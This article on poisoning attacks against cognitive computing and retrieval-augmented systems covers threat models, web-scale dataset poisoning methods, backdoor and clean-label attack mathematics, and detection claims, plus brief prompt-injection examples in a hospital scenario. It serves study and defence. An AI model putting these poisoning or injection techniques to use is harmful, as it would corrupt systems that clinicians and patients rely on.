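# Poisoning attacks on cognitive computing systems: threat models and detection

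## What is a cognitive computing system, and where can its data be poisoned?

In a poisoning attack, an attacker tampers with data that a computer system learns from or looks up, in order to change its later behaviour. A cognitive computing system learns from data, weighs evidence from varied sources and offers answers to support human decisions. Such systems take in data at many points, often from people the operator has never met, and an attacker could tamper with the data at any of them.

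### Two uses of one name

"Cognitive computing" has no agreed definition. After IBM's question-answering system Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, a working group with members from Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and elsewhere tried to write one. The group conceded in KMWorld's *Cognitive computing* that "everyone talks about it, but no one can define it". It decided that a cognitive system must be adaptive (it learns as information and goals change), interactive, stateful (it keeps a record of earlier exchanges) and contextual (it takes account of details such as the user's profile, task and location, and may draw on sensors as well as text).

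IBM's definition was looser. John Kelly, the senior vice president in charge of IBM Research, wrote in *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, a profile for the Computing Research Association, of systems that "learn at scale, reason with purpose, and naturally interact with humans". He contrasted them with older deterministic programs, describing cognitive systems as probabilistic and saying that they produce hypotheses and recommendations from unstructured data. The entry in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the international standard for AI vocabulary, is looser still. It covers any AI system that lets people and machines "interact more naturally", which would include almost any chatbot.

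The name also refers to hardware or algorithms modelled on the brain. In *Communications of the ACM*, Modha and five co-authors (2011) proposed combining neuroscience, supercomputing and nanotechnology to find and deliver "the brain's core algorithms". That August, *Mind-Powered Chip* (Gianchandani, 2011) reported that Modha's group at IBM had designed an experimental brain-like chip under a "cognitive computing initiative" with money from DARPA, the US defence research agency. IBM was therefore using one name for two quite different machines. Scientific American, introducing an interview with Kelly, raised the possibility that brain-like computers would someday make Watson obsolete.

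By 2025 and 2026 the name "cognitive computing" had become rarer in product marketing, though the evidence is patchy. IBM sold parts of its Watson Health business in 2022, and IT Brew's *Where is IBM in the AI craze* (2026) describes Watsonx as the umbrella name for the company's AI products. The 2026 entry in IBM's AI roadmap uses the term "generative computing" and mentions agentic systems. Fortune's tag page *Cognitive Computing* lists no stories between December 2016 and March 2026, which is weak evidence of the same trend. However, IBM still publishes explainers on cognitive computing. Schneider and Smalley, in *What is cognitive computing?*, call it a growing field that simulates human thought to solve problems with ambiguous answers, and IBM's *Cognitive computing versus AI* identifies learning a user's preferences as the distinguishing feature of a cognitive system. The standard also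 keeps the term, with a clause headed "Cognition and cognitive computing" in SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian adoption of its corrected text.

### How Watson answered a question

Watson's builders described the system in unusual detail and kept its stages separate, so readers can see what data each stage depends on. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) traces the whole path from clue to answer.

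Well before Watson answered any question, the team gathered encyclopedias, dictionaries, newswire articles and literary works. Software then enlarged the collection by taking seed documents, fetching related pages from the web, cutting them into self-contained snippets, scoring each snippet for how informative it was with respect to the seed document, and keeping the best. Watson had no web access during play, so this enlarged store and databases of structured facts formed its *evidence corpus*, the documents or facts that a system searches when it answers a question. Because a snippet can be informative without being true, a well-written falsehood on the right topic could in principle have scored highly.

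Watson analysed each clue and, when it helped, split it into simpler questions. One clue asked for the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations. Watson first identified the four countries (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea) and then chose the northernmost, North Korea.

Watson next generated candidate answers. It ran several search engines over the corpus, queried the fact databases, and extracted possible answers from the results, in many cases just the title of a matching document. Breadth mattered more than accuracy at this stage. Watson generated several hundred candidates, and for about 85 percent of questions the right answer was among the top 250. Later stages could not recover the right answer for the remaining questions.

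A lightweight filter then picked roughly 100 candidates for closer study. Watson searched again with each candidate in the query to collect passages that might support or undermine it. More than 50 scoring programs rated that evidence. (*Explaining Watson* (Zadrozny, de Paiva and Moss, 2015) gives a figure of over 400, so either the number grew or people counted differently.) For example, given the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" and the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974", a scorer that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon about equally, while one that compares the logical structure of the two sentences rates Nixon higher because Nixon received the pardon. Other scorers checked dates, geography and the reliability of the source.

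Last, Watson merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined their scores. The team ran the system on questions with known answers and trained models to learn how much each score should count. Watson produced a ranked list with a confidence for the top answer, and did not answer if that confidence was below a certain level. At the time of the article, it was answering about 70 percent of questions and getting about 85 percent of those right.

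One of the team's examples was a question about which country shares Chile's longest land border. Simple search scores favoured Bolivia because the news had so often reported a border dispute between the two countries. Watson still ranked Argentina first, based on geography, supporting passages and source reliability. Nobody had planted those news stories, but an attacker who wanted the wrong answer would try for much the same effect, using many texts that link the words of the question to the wrong name. The attacker would have to get past the same scorers.

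### A hospital assistant

Many present-day assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a language model answers from passages fetched from an evidence corpus. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Like Watson, a RAG assistant may split or rephrase the question, searches a corpus, and often re-sorts the results before using them. Watson then passed its evidence through dozens of separate scorers and a trained combining step, whereas a RAG assistant typically gives a few passages to the language model, which weighs them and writes the answer in a single step. A plain RAG assistant therefore lacks the source-reliability score that an engineer could inspect for a given Watson answer, unless somebody adds one.

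A cognitive computing system could be, for example, a hospital assistant that sorts incoming patient messages by urgency and answers clinicians' questions from the hospital's guidelines, drug lists and protocols.

A *classifier* does the sorting. It is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "urgent" and "routine". Nobody writes its rules by hand. The hospital collects past messages, staff label each one, and *training* adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs match the labels as well as possible. "As well as possible" needs a measure, and that measure is the *loss*: a number that is small when the output agrees with the label and large when it does not. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the labelled class. If the label is "urgent" and the classifier gives "urgent"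 a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a message, yᵢ is its label and f_θ is the classifier with parameters θ. The expression includes no check that a label is correct, so training fits the parameters to false labels just as it does to true ones.

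Question answering relies on *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. The model that produces them is trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. "Maximum daily dose of paracetamol" and "how much acetaminophen is safe in 24 hours" share hardly any words, yet their embeddings should lie near each other. In *retrieval*, the assistant computes the embedding of the clinician's question, finds the handful of stored passages whose embeddings lie nearest, and passes them to the language model. Closeness measures similarity of topic but not accuracy, which was also the weakness of Watson's snippet scoring.

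### Four entry points

The first place data can be poisoned is the training examples. Suppose a contractor labels old messages for the urgency classifier and marks every message that mentions chest tightness as "routine". The classifier learns this error in the next training run. Deleting the bad file afterwards isn't enough, because it has already changed the classifier's parameters. The hospital also has to retrain or repair the model.

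Someone with write access to the guideline folder could instead poison the evidence corpus by adding a page that gives a wrong dose for a common drug. This requires no model training. Once the assistant indexes the page, retrieval can fetch it for any question about that drug. Deleting the page ends its direct effect, but someone has to notice it first, and by then the wrong answer may have been copied into notes or stored conversations.

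Attackers can also poison data through user feedback and stored memory. Nurses correct the assistant's urgency ratings, clinicians mark answers as helpful or not, and the assistant saves notes such as "Dr Patel prefers the 2024 sepsis protocol". If the hospital retrains on the corrections, the people who supply them are writing training examples. Getting a note saved in effect adds a private document to the corpus if the assistant rereads its notes.

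Finally, much of the system comes from elsewhere. The hospital almost certainly bought or downloaded its language model and embedding model rather than training them, so it also inherits the effects of whatever their training data contained. Bedside monitors and patients' wearables send readings that the hospital stores and later learns from. In both cases, the tampering can happen outside the hospital, which may have little *provenance* (a record of where the data came from and who changed it).

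These four openings overlap, as with the nurse's correction that becomes a training example. The division is still useful because different people control each opening: those who label data, edit documents, use the assistant, or sell to the hospital. It also follows rather closely from the traits that KMWorld listed. A system has to accept new examples to adapt, store past exchanges to remember them, and rely on outside sources to use context. An operator could close several of these openings only by giving up features that supposedly make the system cognitive.

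### Poisoning, evasion and prompt injection

*Evasion* is one of two other kinds of attack that look similar to poisoning. The attacker crafts a misleading input to a finished model without changing the system. For example, a patient might work out that the word "crushing" pushes messages to the top of the queue and use it to get a quick reply about a prescription. The classifier still treats the next patient as it did before. Poisoning alters what the system has learned or what it will consult, so it can affect people who have never had any contact with the attacker.

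In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads as input, hoping the model will follow them. For example, a message to the hospital might contain a patient's description of a rash, followed by an instruction for the assistant to rate the message urgent regardless of the rest of its contents. This can work because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it should process as one stream of text.

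Poisoning and prompt injection can overlap. A page in the guideline folder that reads "when asked about this drug, always recommend the following product" is both, since the attacker has planted an instruction in a source that the system consults. A page that only gives a false dose is poisoning but not injection, because it contains no instruction, and a one-off message with a hidden command is injection but not poisoning, because it leaves nothing behind. Poisoning can also be hard to separate from evasion when the attacker forges sensor readings. One forged heart rate that causes an alarm error today is evasion, while a month of forged readings in next year's training data is poisoning. Asking what persists settles most cases. If the system keeps misbehaving towards other users after the attacker stops, something in its data or parameters has changed.

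Some writers use "poisoning" only for attacks on training data. That definition works for a stand-alone classifier, but it fits Watson and RAG assistants poorly because much of what these systems can answer depends on the corpus they search.

### Results on parts, questions about wholes

Few poisoning studies use the term "cognitive computing". *Securing Malware Cognitive Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (Ji, Bowman and Huang, 2019), a paper for an IEEE conference on cognitive computing, comes close, but its title refers to adversarial attacks in general, a term that commonly covers evasion as well as poisoning. Researchers mostly test individual components, such as image classifiers, language models, retrievers and memory stores, and refer to them by those names. We therefore have to infer how the hospital assistant would fare from studies of its components, and Watson's history gives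 grounds for caution about such inferences.

Ferrucci and colleagues spent months adding published algorithms to their early system without significantly affecting its results. Once they had an architecture that worked, the effect of any one algorithm on the final answers kept changing as they added others, because the algorithms overlapped. The combining step also mattered a great deal. When the team tried Watson's architecture on questions from TREC, a US government-run evaluation of search and question-answering systems, it answered about 35 percent correctly. After they added components for that task and retrained the ranking model on TREC questions, it answered more than 60 percent correctly. Five years later, Zadrozny and colleagues complained that people knew how Watson worked but not why, and said they knew of no theory of what happens when a system combines very many scorers of different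 types.

None of this work concerned attacks, but the same difficulty applies to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false page reaches the hospital's language model for 90 percent of the questions it targets, and that the model repeats the false dose in 30 percent of those cases. A study of the retriever alone would report 90 percent success. The clinician would see the false dose for 27 percent of the targeted questions, and fewer patients would receive it if pharmacists check prescriptions. Testing one component can also understate the harm. A slight shift in an embedding model may look harmless in a test of embeddings but still push the one correct guideline out of the few passages that the language model receives.

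## What do threat models assume about the attacker?

A *threat model* describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Claims about poisoning mean little without one. A detector that finds mislabelled patient messages may miss a wrong dose in the guideline folder. Similarly, a detector that catches a labeller who falsifies a tenth of the labels could easily miss a labeller who falsifies a dozen.

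### Goals, knowledge and access

Attackers' goals differ mainly in how much of the system's behaviour they want to change. In an *availability attack*, the attacker wants to make the system worse overall, so that the hospital's urgency classifier misclassifies messages of every kind. In a *targeted attack*, the attacker wants to change the output only for chosen inputs, such as one patient's messages. A *backdoor* is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, the *trigger*. The classifier might learn, for instance, to rate any message containing a particular odd phrase as urgent. NIST, the US standards institute, observes in its AI 100-2 report on attacks against machine learning (2025) that ordinary accuracy checks usually expose availability attacks. Targeted and backdoor attacks can leave average accuracy almost unchanged.

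Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, though they may be able to send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between and might, for example, know the model's design but not its parameters. An attacker with little knowledge can still collect similar data, train a substitute model, craft poison against it and hope the poison also works on the real one. Most black-box poisoning attacks work this way, according to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers. The survey also lists whether the attacker has the target inputs in advance, an assumption that earlier work had left implicit. Some attacks work only on the exact input they were built for, so someone using one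 to misroute a patient's message would need to know its wording beforehand.

Threat models also make assumptions about what the attacker can change. A labeller may control only labels, while other attackers can add examples or alter existing ones. In a *clean-label attack*, the poisoned examples carry labels that look correct to a human reviewer, so the damage has to come from their content. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that floods a customer with spam containing a rival's name. The customer's filter learns to associate the name with spam and starts to block the rival's real emails. The messages really are spam, so nobody has to falsify a label. An attacker who runs the training process has the most freedom, since they can change the data, the procedure or the finished parameters.

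The attacker also has a budget, which includes money, computing time, the number of poisoned examples, and the *poisoning rate* (the share of the training data that the attacker controls). Terms like "small" can mislead here, because in the survey's main table a small amount of poison is anything up to 10 percent of the training set. For a collection of 400 million images, that would allow 40 million poisoned ones.

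Finally, a threat model should specify whether the attacker can influence inputs after deployment. A backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears in an input. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and later inputs. A labeller who plants an odd phrase in the hospital's training messages would also need to send the hospital a message containing that phrase, or know someone who will.

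### Two taxonomies

NIST's 2025 edition covers predictive AI, such as classifiers, separately from generative AI, such as language models. For both, it sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, which can be to disrupt availability, to violate integrity by making the system produce the outputs the attacker wants, or to compromise privacy. For generative systems, it adds a fourth goal, getting around restrictions on their use. It also lists the capabilities each attack needs, such as control of training data, the model, source code or documents that the model reads while running. It divides poisoning of predictive systems into availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning.

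NIST says Cinà and colleagues' framework inspired these classes, but the two differ. Their survey has three classes of attack, which it calls indiscriminate (meaning availability), targeted and backdoor. It treats control over the model as one of three *learning settings*, not as a class of attack. In these settings, the victim may train a model from scratch on outside data, *fine-tune* an existing model (train it further on new data), or have somebody else do all the training.

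The same attack can be classified in different ways. BadNets, a 2017 attack, taught an image classifier to read a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. NIST lists it under backdoor poisoning and describes it as tampering with training images. Cinà and colleagues place it in the outsourced setting because its inventors imagined a dishonest trainer. NIST finds most model poisoning in *federated learning*, in which several organisations train one model by each working on its own records and sending parameter changes to a central server. The survey's categories cover centralised training, but in the shorter article Cinà and colleagues treat federated learning as a special case of outsourcing.

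The survey and NIST also disagree about the attacker's knowledge. When an attacker crafts poison on a substitute model, the survey classes the attack as black-box, even though the attack assumes partial knowledge of the data or the model. NIST discusses the same technique under grey-box. Two papers could therefore report "black-box" results for attackers who know quite different amounts. Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack aimed at violating privacy, whereas NIST cites two studies in which poisoning made it easier to infer facts about the training data as a whole, such as how many records share a sensitive trait.

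The most important difference for a cognitive computing system concerns the evidence corpus. NIST defines poisoning as an attack during training. It uses the phrase "knowledge base poisoning" for false documents in a RAG system, but classifies this as a technique of indirect prompt injection, which works through material the model reads rather than through the user's message. The survey has no obvious category for it, since the attack involves no retraining. NIST would therefore count the guideline page with a false dose as prompt injection, although the page contains no instruction for a filter to find.

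### Who could poison the hospital assistant?

The table applies these dimensions to the hospital assistant. The people in it are invented but plausible, and a real hospital would have to check each row against its own contracts and permissions.

| Entry point | Who could be there | What they can change | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | A contracted labeller | Labels in their own batch | Messages in that batch |
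| | A partner hospital in federated training | Its own examples, and the parameter changes it sends | The shared model as training proceeds |
| Evidence corpus | An insider with write access | Any page in the folder, at any time | Existing pages and the assistant's answers |
| | A web publisher whose pages the hospital imports | Their own pages | Little beyond those pages |
| User feedback and stored memory | A clinician, or someone with a stolen login | Corrections, ratings, saved notes, and their own later questions | Answers to their own questions |
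| Outside models and sensor data | A model supplier | Training data, procedure and parameters | Everything about the model, but perhaps nothing about the hospital's guidelines |
| | A web publisher whose pages the supplier collected | A tiny share of the training data | The list of sources, if the supplier used a public one |

Some combinations of goal and access make little sense. A generally inaccurate model would fail the hospital's acceptance test, so the usual availability attack is a poor choice for a supplier. A model with a backdoor would pass, and so might one altered by *sponge poisoning*, which Cinà and co-workers devised to make a model slower rather than less accurate.

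Patients are easy to overlook as attackers because they have no access to any file, but they write the messages that the hospital later labels and trains on. Someone could send a series of invented emergencies that all contain the same odd phrase. Staff would properly mark them urgent, and with enough of these messages, the classifier might learn to associate the phrase with urgency. The sender would then have planted a clean-label backdoor, which they could use at any time by sending another message with the phrase.

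### How an outsider reaches web-scale training data

The weakest attacker in the table is the web publisher whose pages a model supplier happened to collect. Most poisoning research assumes that such a person can get data into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways to do it.

*Split-view poisoning* exploits the way many large image datasets are distributed. The maintainer publishes a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the pictures from the original sites. When a site's domain name lapses, anyone can buy it and serve any picture they like, so later users receive something different from what the maintainer saw. The attacker can't change the captions, but can see from the published list which captions go with the domains on sale.

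The team examined ten datasets, three of labelled faces and seven of captioned images, including several from the LAION family, the largest of which have billions of entries. By spending $1,000 on expired domains, an attacker could have controlled between roughly 0.01 and 0.8 percent of the images, depending on the dataset (the ranges in the paper's text and table differ slightly). Controlling 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost $60. Older datasets were generally more vulnerable because more of their domains had expired. But COYO-700M was already vulnerable at release, because it had taken nearly a year to collect and some domains had expired in that time.

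This is a threat only if people still download the datasets. To check, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset, returned "not found" to every request, and logged who sent it. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 percent of the dataset's images on those domains and contacted all six. Over six months, they still counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

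The researchers also simulated the attack on their own machines. They chose LAION-400M entries whose captions suited their purpose and whose domains together cost no more than $1,000, replaced 1,000 of the images, and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The model misclassified the chosen picture as intended in 60 percent of cases. Attacks meant to make a safety filter treat a harmless picture as obscene succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The simulation tested only this type of model, not an assistant built on top of it.

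*Frontrunning poisoning* is for attackers who can change a page only briefly. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but people who train models on Wikipedia use periodic snapshots of it, and a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page at that moment. For the English edition, software started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and worked through the articles in order of their ID numbers, at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore predict when it would reach a given article:

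expected time ≈ start of this snapshot + (time of the article in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

If the software reached an article nine hours into the last snapshot, it would probably reach it about nine hours into the next one. Wikipedia doesn't publish the time for each article, so the team worked it out from which edits had made it into the previous snapshot. They estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the article's snapshot on average, while about 32 percent of reversions took longer than an hour. Combining the distributions of timing errors and reversion times, they calculated that malicious edits to 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles could have entered a snapshot. Across the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent.

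Those percentages are not forecasts, because the team made no edits and Wikipedia would surely block an account that tried to vandalise hundreds of thousands of articles in a day. But an attacker targeting twenty articles would face much less resistance and could try again after each reversion.

The remedy for split-view poisoning is to publish a *cryptographic hash* of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so that downloaders can discard anything that no longer matches. By the paper's later version, the maintainers of six of the datasets were supplying such hashes, and the team had added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests they logged. But three datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes. The check also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images originally in the CC3M dataset, 2.9 million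 were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of them matched their hashes. Many of the rest had presumably just been resized or re-encoded. A matching hash also shows only that an image hasn't changed since the maintainer first saw it, so the check can't detect an image that was already poisoned.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia either snapshot its articles in a random order or add a waiting period in which trusted moderators' corrections could still reach the snapshot. They calculated that a random order spread over 24 hours would protect about 89.5 percent of articles, provided attackers didn't keep restoring their edits. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper was published, but Carlini and colleagues reported no change to the snapshots.

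### How strong an attacker should researchers assume?

Researchers disagree about how capable an attacker to assume. Some assume a very capable one, to test defences as hard as possible. Cinà and colleagues concede that the white-box attacker is not always representative of practice, but consider the assumption particularly useful for evaluating defences. The history of research on evasion supports this approach. NIST recounts that researchers repeatedly published defences they had tested against weak attackers, and others then broke them with stronger attacks. Many proposed detectors are also public, so an attacker can read about them and design an *adaptive attack*, one built to get past a known defence.

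Threat models that combine several strong assumptions may describe attackers who do not exist. NIST calls poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process. In their shorter article, Cinà and colleagues make a similar complaint about a clean-label availability attack that works only if the attacker controls the entire training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark partly out of the same concern, that experimental conditions can make attacks look more effective than they are. When Carlini and colleagues searched for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison two of their datasets, they found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was serving advertisements.

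NIST lists real cases of poisoning: users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release on Twitter in 2016, large email campaigns tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and altered ransomware samples caused the VirusTotal scanning service to misclassify a ransomware family. In each case the system kept learning from whatever people sent it, and NIST doesn't mention any attacker having inside knowledge of the models. These incidents therefore support concern about poisoning, but not about white-box attackers in particular. Industry surveys that rank poisoning as companies' greatest fear about machine learning don't support that particular concern either, since they measure worry rather than how often attacks happen. But a successful backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact, so the list of known cases could be short because quieter attacks went unnoticed.

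I think much of the dispute goes away if we separate what the attacker knows from what the attacker can access. It is sensible to assume that the attacker knows the detector, because secrecy is hard to maintain and impossible to measure. Access, however, can often be investigated. Carlini and colleagues considered an attacker with little money, no special skill and no control over captions, and estimated the price of access instead of assuming, as is usual, that the attacker has it. A hospital could similarly check who has write permission to its guidelines and how long a bad edit survives.

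A more powerful attacker doesn't always make for a harder test. NIST notes that *sanitisation* (removing or correcting suspect data before the system uses it) works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data. A test in which 10 percent of the data is poisoned may therefore be an easy one for a detector.

### What a detection claim has to state

Suppose a vendor tells the hospital that its tool finds 95 percent of poisoned training messages. Before anyone could test that claim, the vendor would have to state:

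- What the attacker wants, and what counts as success. For targeted attacks and backdoors this is usually the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the system gives the output the attacker wanted.
- Which data the attacker can change, and whether that means labels, content, new examples or the training process.
- How much they can change, both as a number of examples and as a share of the total.
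- What they know about the data, the model, the inputs they are targeting and the detector itself.
- Whether they can also shape inputs after deployment.
- How the model learns. One clean-label method makes a poisoned example resemble the target in the model's internal representation, and it fails if training changes that representation. A detector tested against it under those conditions would be guarding against an attack that didn't work anyway.
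- What the defender has. Some detectors need a *trusted set*, a small body of data known to be clean, and others need control of training or access to the parameters. A hospital that rents its model as an online service may have neither of the last two.
- How often the tool flags clean data. If 50 of 100,000 messages are poisoned and the tool wrongly flags 1 percent of the clean ones, staff will have to look through about 1,000 false alarms to find 47 or 48 poisoned messages.
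- Whether the test covered the classifier alone or the whole assistant.

Published tests have covered these conditions very unevenly. Cinà and colleagues matched defences for image classifiers with the attacks used to test them. They found around fifty defences tested against triggers that replace a small patch of the image, eleven tested against triggers that look like a natural part of the scene, such as sunglasses, and none tested against clean-label availability attacks in which the attacker optimises the poison.

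## How does poisoned training data change what a system learns?

A classifier simple enough to work out by hand shows how a few false examples can change what training produces.

### Two false messages

Suppose the hospital assistant sorts patient messages by a single risk score. Its training data contains ten "routine" examples with an average score of 2 and ten "urgent" ones with an average of 8. The classifier sets its threshold at the midpoint, 5, and treats anything above it as urgent.

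An attacker adds two messages that score 14 and falsely labels them "routine". The twelve routine scores now total 48, an average of 4, and the line moves to 6. A patient whose message scores 5.5 would have gone to the front of the queue before the attack but now waits, although nobody has changed the message.

The size of the shift depends on what the attacker is allowed to submit. If the system rejected scores above 10, two false examples could move the line no further than about 5.67. The attacker doesn't need false labels to move the line. Two genuine emergencies that score 20, correctly labelled "urgent", would raise the urgent average to 10 and also move the line to 6.

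### The attacker's problem and the victim's problem

Researchers describe poisoning as a two-level optimisation problem, in which one problem sits inside another:

attacker: choose P from C to maximise A(θ\*(P))

victim: θ\*(P) = the θ that minimises (1/(n + m)) · Σ loss(f_θ(x), y), summed over all (x, y) in D and P

D is the set of n clean examples and P is the set of m poisoned ones. Each example has an input x and a label y, and f_θ is the model with parameters θ. C contains every version of P that the attacker could supply, given limits on the number of examples, their labels and how unusual they can look. θ\*(P) denotes the parameters that training produces when the data includes P, and A measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker.

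The risk-score classifier fits this description. Its parameters are the two averages, and its loss is the squared distance between a message's score and the average score for that message's label, because the average minimizes the sum of those squared distances. A could be the number of urgent patients placed in the routine queue.

Cinà and colleagues show that the same two-line formulation covers different kinds of attack if the attacker's objective, A, changes. In an availability attack, A is the model's loss on clean examples outside its training data. In a targeted attack, A is higher when the model gives the attacker's chosen output on the target and performs well on everything else. A backdoor attack has the same two aims, but the attacker measures the first on inputs that contain the trigger.

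The attacker can't evaluate A without solving the victim's problem, so in principle every candidate for P requires training a new model. This takes a line of arithmetic with two averages, but with a deep network, a model made of many layers of simple computing units, it means following the effect of each change through all of training. *MetaPoison* (2020), by Huang, Geiping and colleagues, calls the exact problem intractable for such networks. Much of the research on poisoning has therefore gone into finding shortcuts.

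### Estimating the effect of one example

*Influence functions* are one such shortcut. They come from statistical work of the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern models. The idea is to ask how the parameters would change if one example z counted slightly more in training. If z receives a little extra weight ε, the parameters change at the rate

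dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here θ̂ is the trained model's parameters and L(z, θ̂) is its loss on z. The gradient ∇L lists how fast that loss changes as each parameter changes. H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how steeply that loss rises when the parameters move away from θ̂, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Adding one copy of z corresponds to an ε of roughly 1/n. For the effect on a particular test example z_test, the formula becomes

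change in loss on z_test ≈ −(1/n) · ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ̂)

where ᵀ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.

For one false "routine" message with score 14, the gradient with respect to the routine average is −24 and the relevant entry of H is 1. With 20 training examples, the formula predicts that the routine average will rise by 24/20, or 1.2, but the true rise is 1.09. For two such messages the formula predicts 2.4 and the true rise is 2, so the estimate gets worse as the poison moves the model further. Koh and Liang acknowledge this limit, but their estimates were accurate for small changes. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted effects of removing single examples closely matched the effects measured by retraining. The correlation was still 0.86 for a small deep network that hadn't finished training, where the theory's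 assumptions fail.

An example has a lot of influence if the model fits it badly and few other examples counteract its effect. One of Koh and Liang's experiments, which involved no attacker, shows how much the second condition matters. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. Of the 24 children in the data, they removed 20 who had not been readmitted, leaving four, three of whom had been. The model then misclassified many children in the test set, and each of the four remaining children had 30 to 40 times as much influence on one such error as the next most influential patient. An attacker who can poison only a few records would presumably do best to target a group that the hospital rarely sees.

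An attacker can use the same calculation to find the change to a training example that most increases the loss on a chosen test example. Koh and Liang tried this on a network that distinguished dogs from fish, retraining only its last layer on 1,800 images. The network had originally classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. By making an invisible change to one training image, they flipped the prediction on 335 of the 591, or 57 percent. They flipped 77 percent by altering two training images, and all but one by altering ten. They built a separate poisoned training set for each test image, and they expected the attack to get harder as the training set grew.

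### False labels and optimised insertion

In *label flipping*, the attacker changes the labels of examples but not their content. The contracted labeller could do this without any technical skill. Relabelling two typical urgent messages, each with a score of 8, as "routine" would move the risk-score line from 5 to 5.5. Cinà and colleagues report that random flips can be far less damaging than the best choice of flips, but that finding the best choice is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general. Attackers therefore use approximations.

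*Optimised insertion* lets the attacker design the content of the false examples as well. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) demonstrated it in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, on a classifier that was widely used at the time. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only the examples on the edge of that margin, inside it or on the wrong side of it determine where the boundary goes. The solution also changes smoothly when one example moves a little. The attacker can therefore calculate which small change to a poisoned example would raise the classifier's error most, make that change, update the solution, and repeat.

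Biggio and colleagues tested poisoning on pairs of handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0), with 100 training images, 500 images to guide the attack and about 2,000 test images per digit. They took an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, and then optimised its pixels to increase errors. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. Flipping the label alone had a much smaller effect, so most of the increase came from optimising the pixels.

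The training sets were tiny, however, so a single poisoned image made up about 1% of the data. The results also varied a lot when the team repeated the experiment with different images. The team assumed the attacker knew all the training data, which they called generally unrealistic. The poisoning was also easy to see, because the lower part of a 7 straightened until it resembled a 1.

Nobody has shown that inserting a small amount of poisoned data degrades deep networks. Cinà and colleagues note that the availability attacks that work on deep networks assume the attacker can alter a large part of the training set. In 2022 they considered it unclear whether such attacks could do serious harm in practice.

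### Poison that a careful labeller would approve

Clean-label attacks work on deep networks because tiny changes to an image's pixels can greatly change how the network represents it. Each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, and the network uses the last list, the image's *features*, to choose a class. Two images that look nothing alike to a person can have nearly identical features.

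Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this in an attack called *feature collision*. The attacker picks a target image t, which the network should later misclassify, and a base image b from the class it should end up in. The poison p is the image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

where φ(x) is the list of features for x, ‖·‖² is squared distance, and β sets how much the attacker cares about appearances. The first part of the formula pulls the poison towards the target in the network's features, while the second keeps it looking like the base. A labeller sees a dog and correctly labels it "dog". Training then moves the boundary so that this odd dog falls on the dog side, and the target, a fish with nearly the same features, goes with it.

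Using the same dog-and-fish task as Koh and Liang, Shafahi and colleagues attacked 1,099 target images one at a time, using one poisoned image for each, and succeeded every time. Average accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points from 99.5 percent. But they retrained only the last layer, which had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it was bound to fit every example, including the poison. They warned that a perfect success rate would not generally be possible.

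Training every layer made the attack much harder. The network adjusted its earlier layers until the poisoned example's features were grouped with those of its own class again, and the final decision boundary hardly moved. Blending a faint copy of the target into each poisoned example, and using about 50 of them, brought success rates of up to 60 percent.

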